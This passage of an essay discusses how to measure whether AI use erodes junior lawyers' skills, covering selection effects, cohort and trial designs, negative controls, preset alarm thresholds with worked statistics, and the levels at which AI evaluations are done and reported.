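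Measuring AI's effect on skill requires economists as well as psychologists, because AI can also change whom firms hire. Suppose a firm used to hire 100 juniors, who scored 60 on average. After adopting AI, it hires only the best 50, who would have averaged 68 without AI, but training with AI lowers each of their scores by four points. The average rises from 60 to 64, although every junior is less skilled than they would have been without AI. A psychologist who tested only the firm's current staff would conclude that AI had helped.

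For the cohort, epidemiologists could adapt a design that Parikh and colleagues sketch for studying chatbots and teenage depression. In that design, researchers would start with teenagers who have no diagnosis of depression, record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and adjust for earlier mental health, social media use and friendships. Parikh and colleagues also want researchers to record which AI tools people have access to, which ones they use, how often, for what purpose and how much they depend on them. For lawyers, purpose matters most, because using AI to polish an email takes away little practice in reviewing contracts.

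Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, show what ethnography can add. For seven months they followed eight master's students in Paris who were also doing internships or other professional work, and collected about 600 of their conversations with AI. One student who relied on AI for all her coding felt she had become "just an interface" for code that already existed, which fits the fear that people will lose skills. But a law student found that she had to explain problems to the model repeatedly. This resembles reformulating a confused client's question, which she considered the hardest part of legal reasoning. AI may therefore reduce practice in one skill and add practice in another, and a test of contract review alone would miss the second. A study of eight students at an elite university can't establish how common these experiences are, but it can help psychologists decide what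 to test.

The direction of each study's likely error affects how much its result should count. A clear loss in a three-month trial is strong evidence of harm, at least in the short term, because the trial was too short to capture the full effect. If the cohort shows no loss, that is good evidence against serious harm, because its main bias would make a loss appear even if there were none. The opposite results are less informative. A loss in the cohort alone could come from selection or from years of exposure, and researchers could extend the trial to find out which.

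Several patterns would count against AI as the cause:

- Scores began to fall before firms or law schools had usable AI.
- Scores fell just as much at firms where neither juniors nor their supervisors used it.
- Ethnographers found that juniors still reviewed as many contracts themselves, with as much feedback.
- Skills that AI had not touched declined equally.

The last of these uses a negative control. Suppose juniors who use AI heavily score eight points lower than others on contract review and three points lower on interviewing clients face to face. If they don't use AI to prepare for or practise interviews, the three-point gap suggests they were weaker or less well supervised anyway. If the same bias affects both scores equally, about 8 − 3 = 5 points of the contract-review gap could be due to AI. If the interview gap were also eight points, there would be little reason to attribute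 the contract-review gap to AI.

A whole firm losing access to AI would provide another test. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) describes how researchers use the closure of entire firms to study unemployment, because no single worker's health or ability causes the closure. Similarly, if a supplier withdrew its AI from a law firm, juniors' own habits would not determine who lost it, and researchers could see whether the juniors' unaided scores recovered.

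### Thresholds fixed in advance

*The Singapore Consensus* defines a risk threshold as a level of risk that requires a specific action, often measured by testing the model. Testing the model works for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, which developers can check for before release. Skill loss appears only after people have used AI for some time, so a threshold for it has to apply to people's performance.

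The obvious choice is to set the threshold at the smallest loss that would be serious, but this would miss many real losses. Suppose a five-point loss is serious, individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, and each year researchers test 200 new juniors at firms with AI and 200 at comparable firms without it. The standard error of the difference is

$$15 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}} = 1.5 \text{ points}$$

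| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms if there is no loss | Chance of catching a true five-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of 5 points | 0.04% | 50% |
| A gap of 3 points | 2.3% | 91% |
| A gap of 3 points two years running | 0.05% | 83% |

The third rule is probably the best of these, though it takes an extra year. A real study would need more people, because juniors at the same firm share training and managers. The government should also publish the negative control and the planned response before the first results. Otherwise, a firm that dislikes the result can argue afterwards that the test measured the wrong skill. For example, the planned response could require firms to reserve some contracts for juniors to review alone if there is an alarm and interviewing skills have not fallen as much.

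Inclusion is useful here because someone must decide which skills deserve protection. Partners may care about speed, while juniors may care about whether they are learning enough to become partners. Lund and colleagues want policymakers to treat workers as sources of knowledge about their own jobs and to aim for preparedness rather than prediction. Setting a threshold with a planned response would help policymakers prepare.

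### The model, the user and the wider system

Most tests of AI examine only the model, so they would not answer the question about junior lawyers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. At the capability level, researchers could measure how many flaws the AI finds in a contract. At the human interaction level, they could measure whether a lawyer notices the AI's mistakes and how well the lawyer works without it. The systemic impact level includes whether the profession will have enough capable senior lawyers in ten years.

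A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. An AI that finds 95% of flaws may lead lawyers to stop looking for the other 5%. A small loss of skill that hardly matters in one lawyer could matter a great deal across the whole profession. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed evaluations of generative AI up to October 2023 and found that most were at the capability level, while few examined human interaction or systemic impact.

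Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored how detailed the reporting was on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

The gap in scores between outside studies and developers' release reports probably exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias entered the data because it reported on bias. A developer's release report, however, scored zero on every topic it left out. The scores also measure how fully a source reports its evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

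Outsiders can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. Only 8.06% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who prepare training data and moderate content, and outsiders hardly covered them either, because they depend on developers for the facts. Developers reported less on environmental impact after the third quarter of 2023, so they can evidently stop reporting something they know how to measure. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

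Even the outsiders' high score does not measure effects on jobs, skills or loneliness, because Reuel and colleagues left effects on people and society out of their mapping. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, a review by Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), covers more of these effects. Of its 768 studies on wellbeing, published up to the end of 2024, 54% were conceptual, 28% quantitative and 18% qualitative. Few dealt with cognitive abilities or with how people feel about their lives, and few involved the affected people in the research. More recent trials have filled some of these gaps.

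### The objection to "impact"

Alcaras and Ricci object to studying AI's "impact". They argue that impact researchers treat a job as a list of separate, stable tasks and infer its future from what AI can do. This leaves out unwritten knowledge, the way tasks depend on one another, and the work people do to make AI usable. They prefer to study "consequences", meaning a continuing negotiation in which workers change how they use the technology while it changes their work. On this view, AI's effects on a law firm depend on what partners let juniors use it for and how juniors work around its limits.

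Causal questions still make sense, although the description is right. Hill thought the decisive question was whether changing one feature of the environment would change how often the bad outcome occurred. A law firm could test this for its own AI policy by letting a randomly chosen half of its new juniors use AI from their first day and the other half only after a year. The trial would measure the effect of that policy, including the effects of whatever juniors and their supervisors did in response.

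Studies of consequences make causal claims as well. One of Alcaras and Ricci's participants said that using AI had made him bored with tasks that had not bored him before. He may be right, but he might also have tired of them after six months without AI. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing him with people who did similar work without AI.

The objection is stronger when one result is applied everywhere. If a firm has juniors check every AI draft against the original contract, they may learn a lot, while juniors at a firm that just wants the draft sent out may learn very little. The average effect across both firms could be close to zero and describe neither. Ethnographers can record these differences before the trial, so that another firm can judge which result is likely to apply to its juniors.
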